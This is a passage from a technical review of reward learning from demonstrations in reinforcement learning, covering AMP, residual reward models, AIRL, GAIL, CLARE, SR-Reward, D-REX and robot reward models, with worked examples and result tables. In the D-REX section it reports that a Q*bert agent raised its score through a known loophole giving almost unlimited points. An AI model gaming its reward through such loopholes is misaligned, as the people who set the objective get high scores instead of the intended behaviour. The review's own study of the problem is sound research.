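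Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with this correction, even good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed instead to leave the reward unchanged, bias the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, and reduce this bias to zero over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this as the alternative. The Mario results still show that a learned potential can help when the demonstrations are good, but the task reward may never outweigh the effect of misleading ones.

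### Adding style to a task

Animators have the opposite need, because they want a character to keep the demonstrator's manner after it has mastered the task. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, therefore add the two rewards together:

reward = w_G × task reward + w_S × style reward

The style reward comes from a discriminator much like GAIL's. It compares successive states instead of states and actions, because motion capture records how an actor moves but not the forces behind the movement. The discriminator learns to output D = 1 for recorded motion and D = −1 for the character's own, and the style reward is

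max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

This gives 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in all tasks that had a task reward.

When the task conflicts with the demonstrations, the weights on the two rewards can determine which one the character follows. Suppose the task calls for running but the clips show only walking. Walking might earn a style reward of 1 and a task reward of 0.3, while running might earn a style reward of only 0.2 and a task reward of 1. With equal weights, walking totals 0.65 and running 0.6, so the character will walk, and further training will not change that. If the weights were 0.6 for the task and 0.4 for style, walking would total 0.58 and running 0.68, so the character would run.

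Peng and colleagues observed this effect with a simulated humanoid that had to match target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. On a scale from 0 to 1, its task score was 0.90 with clips of both walking and running, 0.46 with walking clips alone and 0.63 with running clips alone. Characters trained only on walking clips did not run at higher target speeds, and those trained only on running clips could not match the lower ones. The content of the data mattered more than the quantity. With the target fixed at 1 metre per second, a single 18-second clip of a zombie walk was enough for a score of 0.94.

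The combined reward can also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. A character trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it. The discriminator scores one transition at a time, so a new sequence of familiar movements can still earn a high style reward. Another character, after falling forward, tucked into a roll that was in none of the clips. But Peng and colleagues found that, with a large and varied set of clips, the policy tended to imitate only a few of the behaviours and could miss others that suited the task better.

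Roboticists still use the weighted sum of style and task rewards. *DAMP* (2026) applies it to humanoid walking, and *PhysHSI* (2025), a system for humanoids that handle objects, adds a third term that discourages excessive joint torque and speed. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) adjusts the proportion of style to task reward by hand before training. *ADP* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but has the discriminator compare momentum and contact forces instead of posture. In simulation, its humanoids recovered from pushes better than those trained with AMP.

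AMP trains its discriminator alongside the policy, so the style reward changes during training. *FMP* (2026) points out that engineers must retrain the discriminator for every new policy and keep the whole set of clips available. Its own method and Score-Matching Motion Priors first train a generative model on the clips, then freeze it and derive the style reward from it, so the prior can be reused across tasks.

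### A fixed prior with a learned correction

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao and colleagues keep the imitation reward r⁰ fixed and add a residual r′ that they train on comparisons. Their justification, as described earlier, is a normal distribution of possible rewards around r⁰ with variance σ². The single most probable reward given the answers, known as the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, then minimises

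the sum of −log P(answer) over all answers + r′²/2σ²

In the next line of the derivation, Cao and colleagues divide the sum over answers by the number of answers, N, but not the penalty. This changes the result. Suppose the prior scores a bad action 2.5 points above a good one, σ is 1, and a person repeatedly compares the two as single steps and always picks the good one. Under the formula above, the most probable residual raises the good action relative to the bad one by about 1.5 points after one answer, 2.25 after two, and 2.7 after three, which is enough to put the good action ahead. If only the sum over answers is divided by N, the shift stays at 1.5 however many answers the person gives, and the bad action still scores higher.

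The program uses neither formula. Instead of the penalty, it applies tanh at the end of each residual network, which keeps the output between −1 and 1, so the residual shifts the gap by less than 2. A gap of 2.5 in the wrong direction therefore stays above 0.5, even after 10,000 answers. If the error recurs at every step of two 50-step clips, the worse clip still scores at least 25 points higher, and the model still predicts with near certainty that the person will prefer it.

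This limit applies to the reward for one step, whereas an agent maximises the return. Suppose the prior over-rewards the bad action by 2.5 points once, but the good action leads to 100 steps on which the residual adds 0.1 each. With γ at 0.99, those additions raise the return by about 6 points, which more than offsets the error. The residual cannot offset an error that recurs at every step, such as an excessive score for resting the arm in the wrong place.

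An AIRL reward is more likely to have such large gaps than a hand-written one. A reward based on distance in metres varies by fractions of a point across a table. AIRL's f approaches the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. An expert that always takes the same action in a given state gives every other action a probability of zero. The revised version of the paper normalises the prior to limit its spread, but the main text and the appendix give different formulas, so it is unclear how large an error the residual can still correct.

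### How Cao and colleagues made the imitation prior

In the revised version, the demonstrations for each task with numerical states are 50 attempts by one trained SAC policy acting deterministically. Cao and colleagues ran AIRL on them until its success rate reached 100 per cent, then froze the reward. For tasks with camera images, the July 2025 version reports 100 demonstrations, while the revised version reports 100 for pressing the button and 500 for sweeping a puck into a hole.

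The object's position varies between attempts, but the same policy made every recording, so the recordings probably contain few mistakes or recoveries. The rule for when to freeze the reward is also a weak check on the reward's quality, because a success rate reached during AIRL training measures the performance of the agent that learned alongside the reward. In the retraining experiments, such an agent could succeed even when its reward could not train a new agent.

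### Results with plentiful, correct answers

The baseline, PEBBLE, learns its whole reward from comparisons and begins by exploring without any reward. In the July 2025 version, a script with access to the true reward answered 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 10,000 comparisons over a million steps. The revised version allots 5,000 comparisons to the button task.

Cao and colleagues also wrote priors by hand: the negative distance from the robot's hand to the object, the negative distance from the object to its target, and the sum of the two. The table gives success rates in per cent from the July 2025 version, averaged over all of training, so a method scores higher if it learns sooner. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

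| Prior | Button-press | Sweep-into | Window-open | Door-unlock | Door-open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 70.6 | 28.2 | 84.4 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Object to target | 75.7 | 32.3 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Hand to object | 86.6 | 48.8 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 76.3 |
| Both distances | 88.1 | 48.8 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Imitation (AIRL) | 74.4 | 40.8 | 86.4 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
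| True reward, no comparisons | 91.4 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 89.0 |

The imitation prior beat PEBBLE on every task, by about 7 points on average. The confidence intervals are about 7 points either way, so only the 13-point gain on Sweep-into is clearly larger than this uncertainty. A one-line reward for moving the hand towards the object beat the imitation prior on four of the five tasks. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good prior should reward the first stage of a task, which here is reaching the object. But the hand-written rule needs the object's exact position, whereas AIRL can learn from recordings without anyone specifying which distance matters.

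The imitation prior looked much stronger with camera images. In the July 2025 version, it scored 89.5 per cent on Button-press and 66.4 per cent on Sweep-into, while PEBBLE scored 60.2 and 1.6 per cent. The best hand-written prior available there, the distance from the hand to the object's starting position, scored 74.9 and 44.9 per cent.

However, the agent with the imitation prior also started with an image encoder, a network that turns images into useful numbers, which AIRL had already trained. When Cao and colleagues gave every method this encoder, the agents with hand-written priors improved and overtook the agent with the imitation prior, although it still learned faster. PEBBLE still did poorly, especially on Sweep-into. The encoder therefore explains much of the imitation prior's advantage over the hand-written priors, but not all of the gap between PEBBLE and the methods with a prior.

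### The prior alone, and the prior reversed

To measure the residual's contribution, Cao and colleagues also trained agents on priors without comparisons. In the July 2025 version, none of these agents succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on Door-unlock, while adding the residual raised success to 100 per cent. On some other tasks, the sum of both distances was enough without the residual. With camera images, agents trained on the hand-written priors alone almost never succeeded.

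The discussion of these runs gives no separate score for the AIRL reward, and the image runs cover only the hand-written priors. The experiment therefore supports adding comparisons to a prior in general, but it does not measure how well an agent trained on the frozen imitation reward could perform.

Another test reversed the prior by multiplying the sum of both distances by −1, which rewarded the robot for staying away from the object and keeping the object away from its target. An agent trained on this prior alone learned nothing useful, but with the residual added it reached 100 per cent success in the July 2025 version. The residual learned to match the scripted answers almost perfectly within 50,000 steps. On Door-unlock, learning with the reversed prior was still slower than with PEBBLE.

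The reversed prior is fairly easy to correct because the residual network receives the prior's value as an input and only has to output −2 times that value. Suppose the hand is 30 centimetres from the button and the button is 5 centimetres from its pressed position. The correct prior is −0.35 and the reversed one is 0.35, so a residual of −0.70, which is well within the network's limits, restores the correct value. An imitation reward that is accurate in front of the button and arbitrary behind it is harder to correct, because the residual must learn a different correction in each place.

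### Few answers and wrong answers

Cao and colleagues then reduced the number of comparisons, either by asking fewer questions each time or by asking less often. The table gives final success rates in per cent after a million steps, all from the July 2025 version.

| Task and questions asked | Total comparisons | PEBBLE | Hand-to-object prior | Imitation prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press, 25 every 5,000 steps | 5,000 | 93.6 | 99.0 | 71.3 |
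| Button-press, 50 every 10,000 steps | 5,000 | 90.6 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Button-press, 50 every 20,000 steps | 2,500 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 82.5 |
| Button-press, 10 every 5,000 steps | 2,000 | 85.3 | 98.0 | 76.3 |
| Button-press, 5 every 5,000 steps | 1,000 | 59.0 | 96.0 | 45.6 |
| Sweep-into, 25 every 5,000 steps | 5,000 | 38.0 | 94.3 | 79.3 |

The agent did worse with the imitation prior than with no prior in three of the six conditions, all three of them on Button-press with small batches of questions. Cao and colleagues suggest that the imitation reward alone does not guide the agent well enough, so the residual has to learn more from few answers. This explanation fits the result with 1,000 comparisons, but it does not explain why the largest shortfall, 22 points, occurred with 5,000.

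The first two rows also have the same task, kind of prior and total number of comparisons, yet the imitation prior's result differs by 22 points between them. Either this prior is very sensitive to when the answers arrive, or five runs per condition are too few to measure its performance reliably.

The ranking changes when the agents are compared by true return. With 1,000 comparisons, the agent with the imitation prior succeeded less often than PEBBLE but had a higher average return, 3,139 against 2,143. With 2,000 comparisons, it again had the higher return, 3,153 against 2,915. It was worse on both measures only in the first row, with 5,000 comparisons.

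Two further experiments on Button-press made the answers unreliable. In one, the script chose each answer at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the true reward. In the July 2025 version, PEBBLE averaged 75.1 per cent success over training, compared with 85.8 per cent for the hand-to-object prior and 69.4 per cent for the imitation prior.

These scores are close to those with perfect answers because this kind of randomness rarely changes an answer. If two clips differ by 0.1 points of true reward per step, their totals over 50 steps differ by 5, and the script picks the better clip more than 99 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of mistakes between nearly equal clips.

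In the other experiment, the script gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, regardless of how different the clips were. Average success fell to 18.4 per cent for PEBBLE, 34.1 for the hand-to-object prior and 34.7 for the imitation prior. One reason may be that the training loss for a wrong answer grows with the predicted difference between the clips. If the model correctly predicts that one clip leads by 25 points and the script gives the opposite answer, the loss is 25, whereas a correct answer adds almost nothing. A few wrong answers about very different clips can then train the residual to counteract a correct prior.

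The July 2025 version reports no results for the imitation prior with human answers or on a physical robot. In the test with people, who answered 400 comparisons on Window-open, the prior was the distance from the object to its target. They also saw each clip's total reward on screen, so their answers were not fully independent of the true reward. For the tests on a real Franka arm, Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with hand-written distance priors and scripted answers. On a task that involved picking up a cube, the policy trained with a prior for 600,000 steps succeeded in 85 per cent of real attempts, while PEBBLE's never succeeded.

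### Is limited coverage to blame?

Cao and colleagues attribute the imitation prior's weaker results to the demonstrations. In the July 2025 version, they write that the reward "suffers from the distribution of the demonstrations", and in the revised version they cite the demonstrations' limited coverage. This is plausible, since 50 attempts by one competent policy contain little information about the states an agent visits early in training. But in neither version do they test the explanation by varying the number or variety of demonstrations on the same task. They used more demonstrations for the image-based tasks, but also changed what the agent could observe and how it learned.

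Other causes could produce the same pattern. The residual method skips PEBBLE's initial exploration, and on Door-unlock it did slightly worse than PEBBLE when the prior was zero everywhere, so an imitation prior has to make up for the missing exploration before it brings any net benefit. AIRL's reward may also have been wrong by more than the residual could correct, or it may have lost accuracy, late in its own training, on the states that an unskilled policy visits. An experiment could separate these causes by comparing rewards learned from 50 similar demonstrations with rewards learned from 50 that include mistakes and recoveries, while keeping the task, the scale of the prior and the schedule of questions fixed.

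## How much do the number, variety and quality of demonstrations matter?

Most experiments vary the demonstrations, keep the training method fixed, and score the agent on the true task. This measures the policy, and the retraining experiments showed that a policy's performance is weak evidence about the reward. A few studies also test the reward itself, by comparing its scores with the true ones or by retraining an agent on it.

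### More recordings of the same expert

Extra demonstrations add little when they all come from one trained policy. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran GAIL on expert data from four simulated bodies, with about 15,000 expert steps in one experiment and about 3,000 in another. The ant scored 5,660 with the larger set and 5,542 with the smaller, the half-cheetah 9,278 and 9,194, and a two-legged walker 3,703 and 3,533. Only the swimmer lost a noticeable share of its score, which fell from 294 to 244, and its results with the smaller set varied widely.

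In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth state-action pair from each. Even with so little data, the agents learned excellent policies on the four easiest tasks, which all involved walking or running.

Neither study froze a reward, so they show only that a small sample of a consistent expert is enough to imitate it. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the reward. Azad and colleagues trained agents on 10, 50, 100 or 500 expert trajectories using *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without practising. Every agent did worse with fewer trajectories, including those that cloned the expert and those that had the task's true reward. Because the true reward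 doesn't depend on the number of trajectories, Azad and colleagues attribute the decline to the offline learning algorithm rather than the learned reward.

That is a reasonable reading, but the test is undemanding because offline algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour. The agent seldom reaches states where a reward learned from 10 trajectories would be worse than one learned from 500.

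### Where the demonstrations start

The number of separate demonstrations matters more if the task starts differently each time. Suppose the button is in an awkward corner in 5 per cent of random starts. Then 11 demonstrations have a 57 per cent chance of never including this case, and 50 have an 8 per cent chance. Someone who can choose the starting positions can include it with a single demonstration.

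Few experiments test this cleanly. Azad and colleagues used three robot-arm tasks in which the starting and goal positions vary. Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than cloning on picking up a cube (97 versus 92), stacking cubes (71 versus 51) and turning a tap (52 versus 20). On walking tasks, the two approaches had been about equal. A learned reward may therefore help more when starting positions vary, but the arm tasks also take longer and require more precise contact, which could also explain the difference.

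In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) try to make up for missing starting states with demonstrations of other tasks. Their discriminator receives a sample demonstration and a state-action pair, and predicts whether the pair is expert behaviour for the task in the sample. It can then learn competent movement from many related tasks, and needs only a few demonstrations of the new one.

The discriminator still gives little guidance in states far from any expert's, so Liu and Zhang add a second network, p(s), which estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. They fix p at 0 in the expert's states and push it up everywhere else, subject to the rule that one step can change it by no more than a set amount ζ. The reward is

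d(s, a) + λ × [p(s) − p(s′)]

where d is the discriminator's score and λ a weight. If ζ is 0.01 and the arm is 20 steps off the expert's path, p is 0.2, and each step back towards the path earns 0.01λ. Across mazes, block stacking and robot manipulation with varied layouts, agents succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points above the best of nine other methods on each task. The price is a collection of related demonstrations plus practice in the new task. The scores are for agents that trained alongside the reward.

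To learn a reward that still works when the dynamics change, an engineer needs demonstrations from varied environments as well as varied starting states. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates next. The learner first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. This substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a transferable reward. Their guarantee holds for any new dynamics, and its rate does not worsen as the number of available environments grows. However, the method requires someone to be able to place the expert in each chosen environment.

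### Human and machine experts

Orsini and colleagues also compared recordings of people with recordings of trained agents on two tasks, opening a door and hammering in a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. The best settings differed between the two kinds of data. With human data, the discriminator did better as a smaller network with a lower learning rate and stronger measures against overfitting. It also did better when it was given only the states, whereas including the actions helped on most tasks with agent data.

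Even the best reward formula differed between machine and human demonstrations. It was AIRL's, log D − log(1 − D), with machine data and GAIL's, −log(1 − D), with human data, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. When D is 0.001, AIRL's reward is −6.9 and GAIL's is 0.001. If D falls to one in a million, AIRL's reward drops to −13.8 while GAIL's stays near zero. AIRL's formula therefore gives an agent increasingly negative rewards for behaviour the expert never showed, even when the agent has no alternative.

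With the human recordings, it sometimes had none. People decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, but the agent's attempts always lasted exactly 200. People also pause to think, so a recording may contain many idle steps before the one that matters. Orsini and colleagues suspect that an exact match was impossible and that the milder formula was less affected by this.

The comparison covers only two tasks, and some of the human demonstrations of hammering scored so low that they probably failed, so it is partly a comparison of good and bad demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues also tested only the signal that trains the original agent, not the state-only reward that AIRL is meant to recover. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that record demonstrations only from trained agents, such as Cao and colleagues' work on an imitation prior. A prior learned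 from people might behave quite differently.

### Flawed experts

Quality matters more than quantity. Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators who each contributed 5,000 steps, some from a fully trained agent and some from an early version of it. They ran GAIL on the fully trained agent's steps alone and on all the steps.

| Body | Expert steps only | Mixture, half expert | Mixture, one-tenth expert |
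|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,660 | 1,387 | 1,440 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,278 | 3,036 | 3,163 |
| Swimmer | 294 | 77 | 37 |
| Walker | 3,703 | 949 | 738 |

On the ant and the half-cheetah, demonstrations that were half expert and half poor lowered GAIL's performance as much as demonstrations that were 90% poor. The average returns of the two mixtures imply that the weaker, early policy scored about 1,250 on the ant, so GAIL hardly improved on it even when half the data came from the expert. One likely reason is that no single policy can reproduce such a mixture, because a policy that makes the runner stumble at every other step never reaches the speeds in the expert's data.

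Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, uses differences between demonstrators to estimate the quality of their steps. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose Ann takes 90 per cent of her steps from the skilled policy, Ben takes 10 per cent of his from it, and both contribute the same number of steps. The probability that Ann produced a typical skilled step is then 0.9, and the probability that she produced a typical clumsy one is 0.1. If the shares are 15 and 5 per cent, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.47, so the demonstrator's identity gives much less information about quality.

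The method isn't given Ann's and Ben's skill levels, so it alternates between scoring the steps and estimating the demonstrators' skill from those scores. The scores can come out reversed, with bad steps rated above good ones, so a person checks a handful of labels to catch this. The score then serves as the agent's reward, and the agent's own steps help correct it during training. With the half-expert mixture, the ant scored 6,085 and the walker 3,959, both slightly above GAIL trained on expert steps alone. With the one-tenth mixture, they scored 5,932 and 2,962.

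Pan and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the scores. In the one-tenth mixture, only 43 to 79 per cent of the steps first labelled as skilled were correctly labelled, depending on the body. After the corrections, 88 to nearly 100 per cent were. These figures cover only the recorded steps, not the states a new agent would reach. The method also assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies. Pan and colleagues set the number of steps to label as skilled from the true share of expert steps, which someone with real recordings would not know.

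*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a tutoring system and clinical records. Adding suboptimal trajectories without ranking them by quality made the learned policies worse, but a method that used the ranking benefited from these trajectories.

Azad and colleagues saw no such damage when they mixed expert trajectories with those of a moderately good policy. Agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and on the walker the mixture gave higher returns than expert data alone. The moderately good policy may have been better than Pan and colleagues' early agents. Azad and colleagues' agents also learned offline and, unlike GAIL's, did not have to reproduce the mixture.

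### Weighting mixed data by what a model can predict

Lower-quality recordings can be useful for what they show about the environment, even if nobody should copy them. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to learn a reward without any new practice. It first fits a world model, made up of several neural networks, to all the recordings and estimates how uncertain each of the model's predictions is. It then alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy inside the model. Each reward update raises the reward on recorded steps and lowers it on steps that the current policy generates in the model.

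In CLARE, the weight of a recorded step depends on how uncertain the model is there. Suppose there are 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 others, and the uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold on 1,000 of each. CLARE moves all the weight from the 1,000 uncertain expert steps to the 8,000 steps that the model predicts well, dividing it evenly among them. A predictable expert step then has nine times the weight of a predictable step from the other recordings.

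The other recordings therefore receive reward for being predictable, whether or not the behaviour in them was good. If the model has no uncertainty about any expert step, these other recordings get no weight in the reward and serve only to train the model.

Yue and colleagues compared three datasets of 10,000 steps. "Medium" steps came from a moderately good policy.

| Body | All expert | Half expert, half medium | Half expert, half random |
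|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopper | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Ant | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

CLARE had the best score among six methods in 11 of these 12 cases. On the ant and the half-cheetah, medium steps were almost as good as the expert steps they replaced. But every dataset had 10,000 steps in total, so the mixed ones had only half as many expert steps. The table therefore doesn't show whether someone with 5,000 expert steps should add 5,000 medium ones.

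Variety may have some value of its own, since behavioural cloning on the half-cheetah scored 242 with expert steps alone and 2,375 with the medium mixture. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues varied the size of an equal mixture of expert and medium steps from 2,000 to 100,000, and CLARE reached the expert's level on each body once it had enough data.

Yue and colleagues also tested the reward by training a new agent on it in the real environment. The agent learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's built-in caution. They did not repeat this test for each mixture, so the evidence on how data quality affects CLARE comes from its policies.

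The method's main drawbacks are that it needs a world model and a suitable value of u. With a lower u, the method relies on the model in fewer places. Lower values worked better in the test that Yue and colleagues plot, but the effect differed between tasks and they had to tune u. Tuning requires scoring the resulting policies, which is difficult when the true reward is unknown.

### Rewarding the expert's usual path

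The SR-Reward method of Azad and colleagues needs neither a world model nor a discriminator. It starts from the *successor representation*, a list of how much the expert will visit each feature of the environment from a given step onwards, with later visits discounted. A network learns this list, M, from the rule

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γM(s′, a′)

where φ holds the features of the current step. The reward is the length of the list treated as a vector, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

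Azad and colleagues interpret this length as a count of how often the expert visits the step. A small example suggests that it also measures something else. Take γ = 0.9, give each state its own feature, leave out the actions, and suppose the expert approaches the button and then holds it down for good. When the button is held, M has a single entry of 10, so the reward is 10. One step earlier the entries are 1 and 9, and the reward is 9.06. Two steps earlier they are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, and the reward is 8.21. The expert passes through each approach state once, yet the reward rises along the way. It depends on how soon the expert settles into a place where it stays, which makes it a usable signal of progress. (In training, a further term pushes rewards above 1 back down.)

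The calculation only covers recorded steps. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and it may guess too high. Azad and colleagues therefore add random noise to recorded states and actions and train the reward at each altered step to equal the original reward multiplied by

exp(−distance / σ²)

With σ = 0.3, the value used for the robot-arm tasks, the altered step keeps 72 per cent of the reward at a distance of 0.03, 33 per cent at 0.1 and 4 per cent at 0.3.

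In one ablation, Azad and colleagues tested the reward directly by adding increasing amounts of noise to expert trajectories in a task where a hand moves an object. A reward trained without the altered steps gave corrupted and clean trajectories similar totals. When training included those steps, the total fell at the first small disturbance and then dropped steeply. Policy performance on the three robot-arm tasks was similar or better with the altered steps, and the gains were larger on the harder tasks. On cube stacking, too much noise hurt performance, as did a large σ, which gives clumsy steps nearly the same reward as good ones. Azad and colleagues recommend noise about as large as the typical spread in the recordings, and a σ three to seven times that.

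The main results are weaker evidence for the quality of the learned reward than they appear. On the ant, agents scored 82 or 83 with the learned reward, depending on the offline algorithm, and 84 or 87 with the true reward. But behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, scored 86, so doing well on this test hardly depends on having a good reward. When Azad and colleagues instead trained a half-cheetah with live practice, it performed notably worse with the learned reward than with the true one. The added noise only produces examples near the recordings, and a practising agent soon goes beyond them. Azad and colleagues therefore recommend the method for offline use.

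### The cost of caution

Lowering the reward away from the demonstrated path removes falsely high rewards there, but it can also keep the agent from finding a better solution that the expert never showed. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step on which the button is held down, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The expert takes 60 steps to reach the button, which gives a discounted return of 54.7. A shortcut through states missing from the demonstrations takes 40 steps and gives 66.9.

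Suppose we subtract a penalty p for every step in unrecorded states. This lowers the shortcut's discounted value by 33.1p, so the shortcut stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 0.37. Suppose the learned reward also wrongly gives 1.5 per step in an unrecorded corner near the start. Staying there forever is worth about 100 × (1.5 − p), and the agent will prefer it to the expert's route unless p exceeds 0.95. Any uniform penalty large enough to keep the agent out of the corner therefore also rules out the shortcut. A single penalty can keep the agent out of the corner and still allow the shortcut only if the false reward is below about 0.92 per step.

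A penalty that depends on the network's uncertainty, as in CLARE, can do better if the uncertainty is high in the corner and low along the shortcut. That requires recordings of the shortcut's dynamics, though these need not come from an expert. The distance term of Liu and Zhang instead lowers the agent's reward when it moves away from the expert's states and raises it by the same amount when it returns, so the changes cancel over a detour, apart from discounting. But the term cannot keep the agent out of the corner if the discriminator's score there is high enough.

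How much caution is right also depends on how good the demonstrator is. Staying close to the demonstrations sacrifices little if they are nearly optimal, but it guarantees a mediocre result if they are mediocre.

### Examples of worse behaviour

One can generate bad behaviour and learn from it, instead of assuming that everything unrecorded is bad. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which clones the demonstrator and then runs the clone with a fraction ε of its actions replaced by random ones. A run with ε = 0.25 should usually be better than one with ε = 0.75, so D-REX can rank the runs without human input. A network then learns a reward from pairs of runs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would from a person's comparisons.

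If holding the button becomes rarer as the noise increases, the network learns that holding it is good. A feature that is equally common at every noise level is probably irrelevant to the task. The training data also range from competent to random behaviour, so they include many of the clumsy states in which a new agent starts.

For the two walking tasks, Brown and colleagues used a single demonstration and generated 100 ranked runs from 20 noise levels. For seven Atari games, they used 10 demonstrations and five noise levels. They compared the learned reward with the true returns of trajectories from better-trained agents, which they had not used to learn the reward, and found fairly strong correlations on most tasks. They then trained new agents on the learned reward.

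| Task | Best demonstration | New agent on the D-REX reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| Half-cheetah | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 |

The new agents beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. They could hardly have done this with a reward that kept them near the demonstrated path. However, the demonstrators were partly trained agents with much room for improvement, and each score is the best of three training runs, selected using the true reward. The Q*bert agent raised its score with a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, which the demonstrations were presumably not meant to teach. On Pong, the new agent did far worse than its demonstrators.

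Brown and colleagues prove that each random constraint on the reward halves the remaining ambiguity, so ten would remove 99.9 per cent of it. Noisy runs do not provide random constraints, because many of them give the same information. Random actions show that clumsiness is bad, but they reveal little about which of two competent strategies the expert would prefer. In the example with three destinations, noise would send the agent to L and M equally often, and the reward would rank both below G without distinguishing between them. Kim and colleagues point out a related gap in ranking methods, which get no information from comparing two demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

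### Reward models trained on robots' failures

Recent reward models for robots learn from real or constructed failures on a much larger scale. These neural networks take a video and an instruction and estimate how far the robot has got with the task. *RoboReward* (2026) starts from datasets of mostly successful attempts and constructs failures by pairing recordings with instructions they do not fulfil and by cutting successful attempts short. This yields 54,135 extra examples with hardly any new robot time. But a shortened success looks competent up to the cut, so it can't show a slipping grip or a dropped object.

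*Robometer* (2026) trains on actual failures as well as successes. Its dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. A successful attempt can be labelled with steady progress from start to finish, but it is unclear how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment. The model therefore learns to estimate progress from the successes and uses the failures in comparisons, where it only has to learn which of two trajectories is better.

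Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 85,969 failed and 38,385 successful attempts at 85 simulated tasks, all by one robot control model. For 29,500 of them, they recorded what went wrong, when, and whether the robot recovered. Their reward combines the change in estimated progress, a bonus for estimated success at the end, and penalties for detected mistakes. If progress rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and falls back when the robot drops the object, the robot gains 0.2, loses it again, and is also penalised for the drop. A cap on the penalties limits the harm from a false alarm.

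On held-out recordings, Zhao and colleagues' model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for Robometer and 54 per cent for the smaller RoboReward model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' model had trained on other attempts at the same tasks, an advantage the older models probably lacked, so the gap probably reflects the coverage of the training data as much as the method. Robometer was unreliable on this robot's behaviour even after training on a million trajectories.

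Agents trained on the frozen reward succeeded in 50.6 per cent of attempts over five tasks. The success rate was about 40 per cent with a version that estimated only progress and success, and 41 per cent with the simulator's own success signal. The simpler version had also trained on the failures and estimated progress slightly better than the full one, so the improvement seems to come from penalising specific mistakes. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on successes alone, which would have shown what the failures contribute.

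Describing mistakes takes work, so a language model drafted the annotations. These matched the human reference 82 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent agreement between two human reviewers. Zhao and colleagues also used the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. In simulation, choosing demonstrations to address observed failures gave policies a 16.7 per cent higher relative success rate than choosing them at random. On real robots, demonstrations of how to correct a mistake gave 8.9 per cent more success than ordinary successful demonstrations.

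## When does a demonstration-based reward make learning unstable?

Researchers use "unstable" for at least three different problems. In adversarial methods, the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, sometimes so sharply that the agent loses what it has learned. An agent can also stall, meaning its success rate stops rising well below the expert's, however long it practises. And two runs of the same program may end very differently because of the *random seed*, the number that sets the networks' starting weights and the agent's random choices. These problems have different causes and so need different remedies; for example, an upper limit on the reward can prevent sudden jumps but doesn't help an agent whose reward has stopped changing.

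### A reward that keeps moving

GAIL rewards each of the agent's steps with −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. The reward is 0.69 when the discriminator can't distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's (D = 0.5). It rises to 2.3 at D = 0.9, 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 6.9 at D = 0.999, and has no upper limit. A small change in D therefore affects the reward much more when D is close to 1. Raising D by 0.009 adds 0.02 to the reward if D starts at 0.5, but 2.3 if it starts at 0.99. If the agent can repeat that step indefinitely and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the second change raises its expected return by 230.

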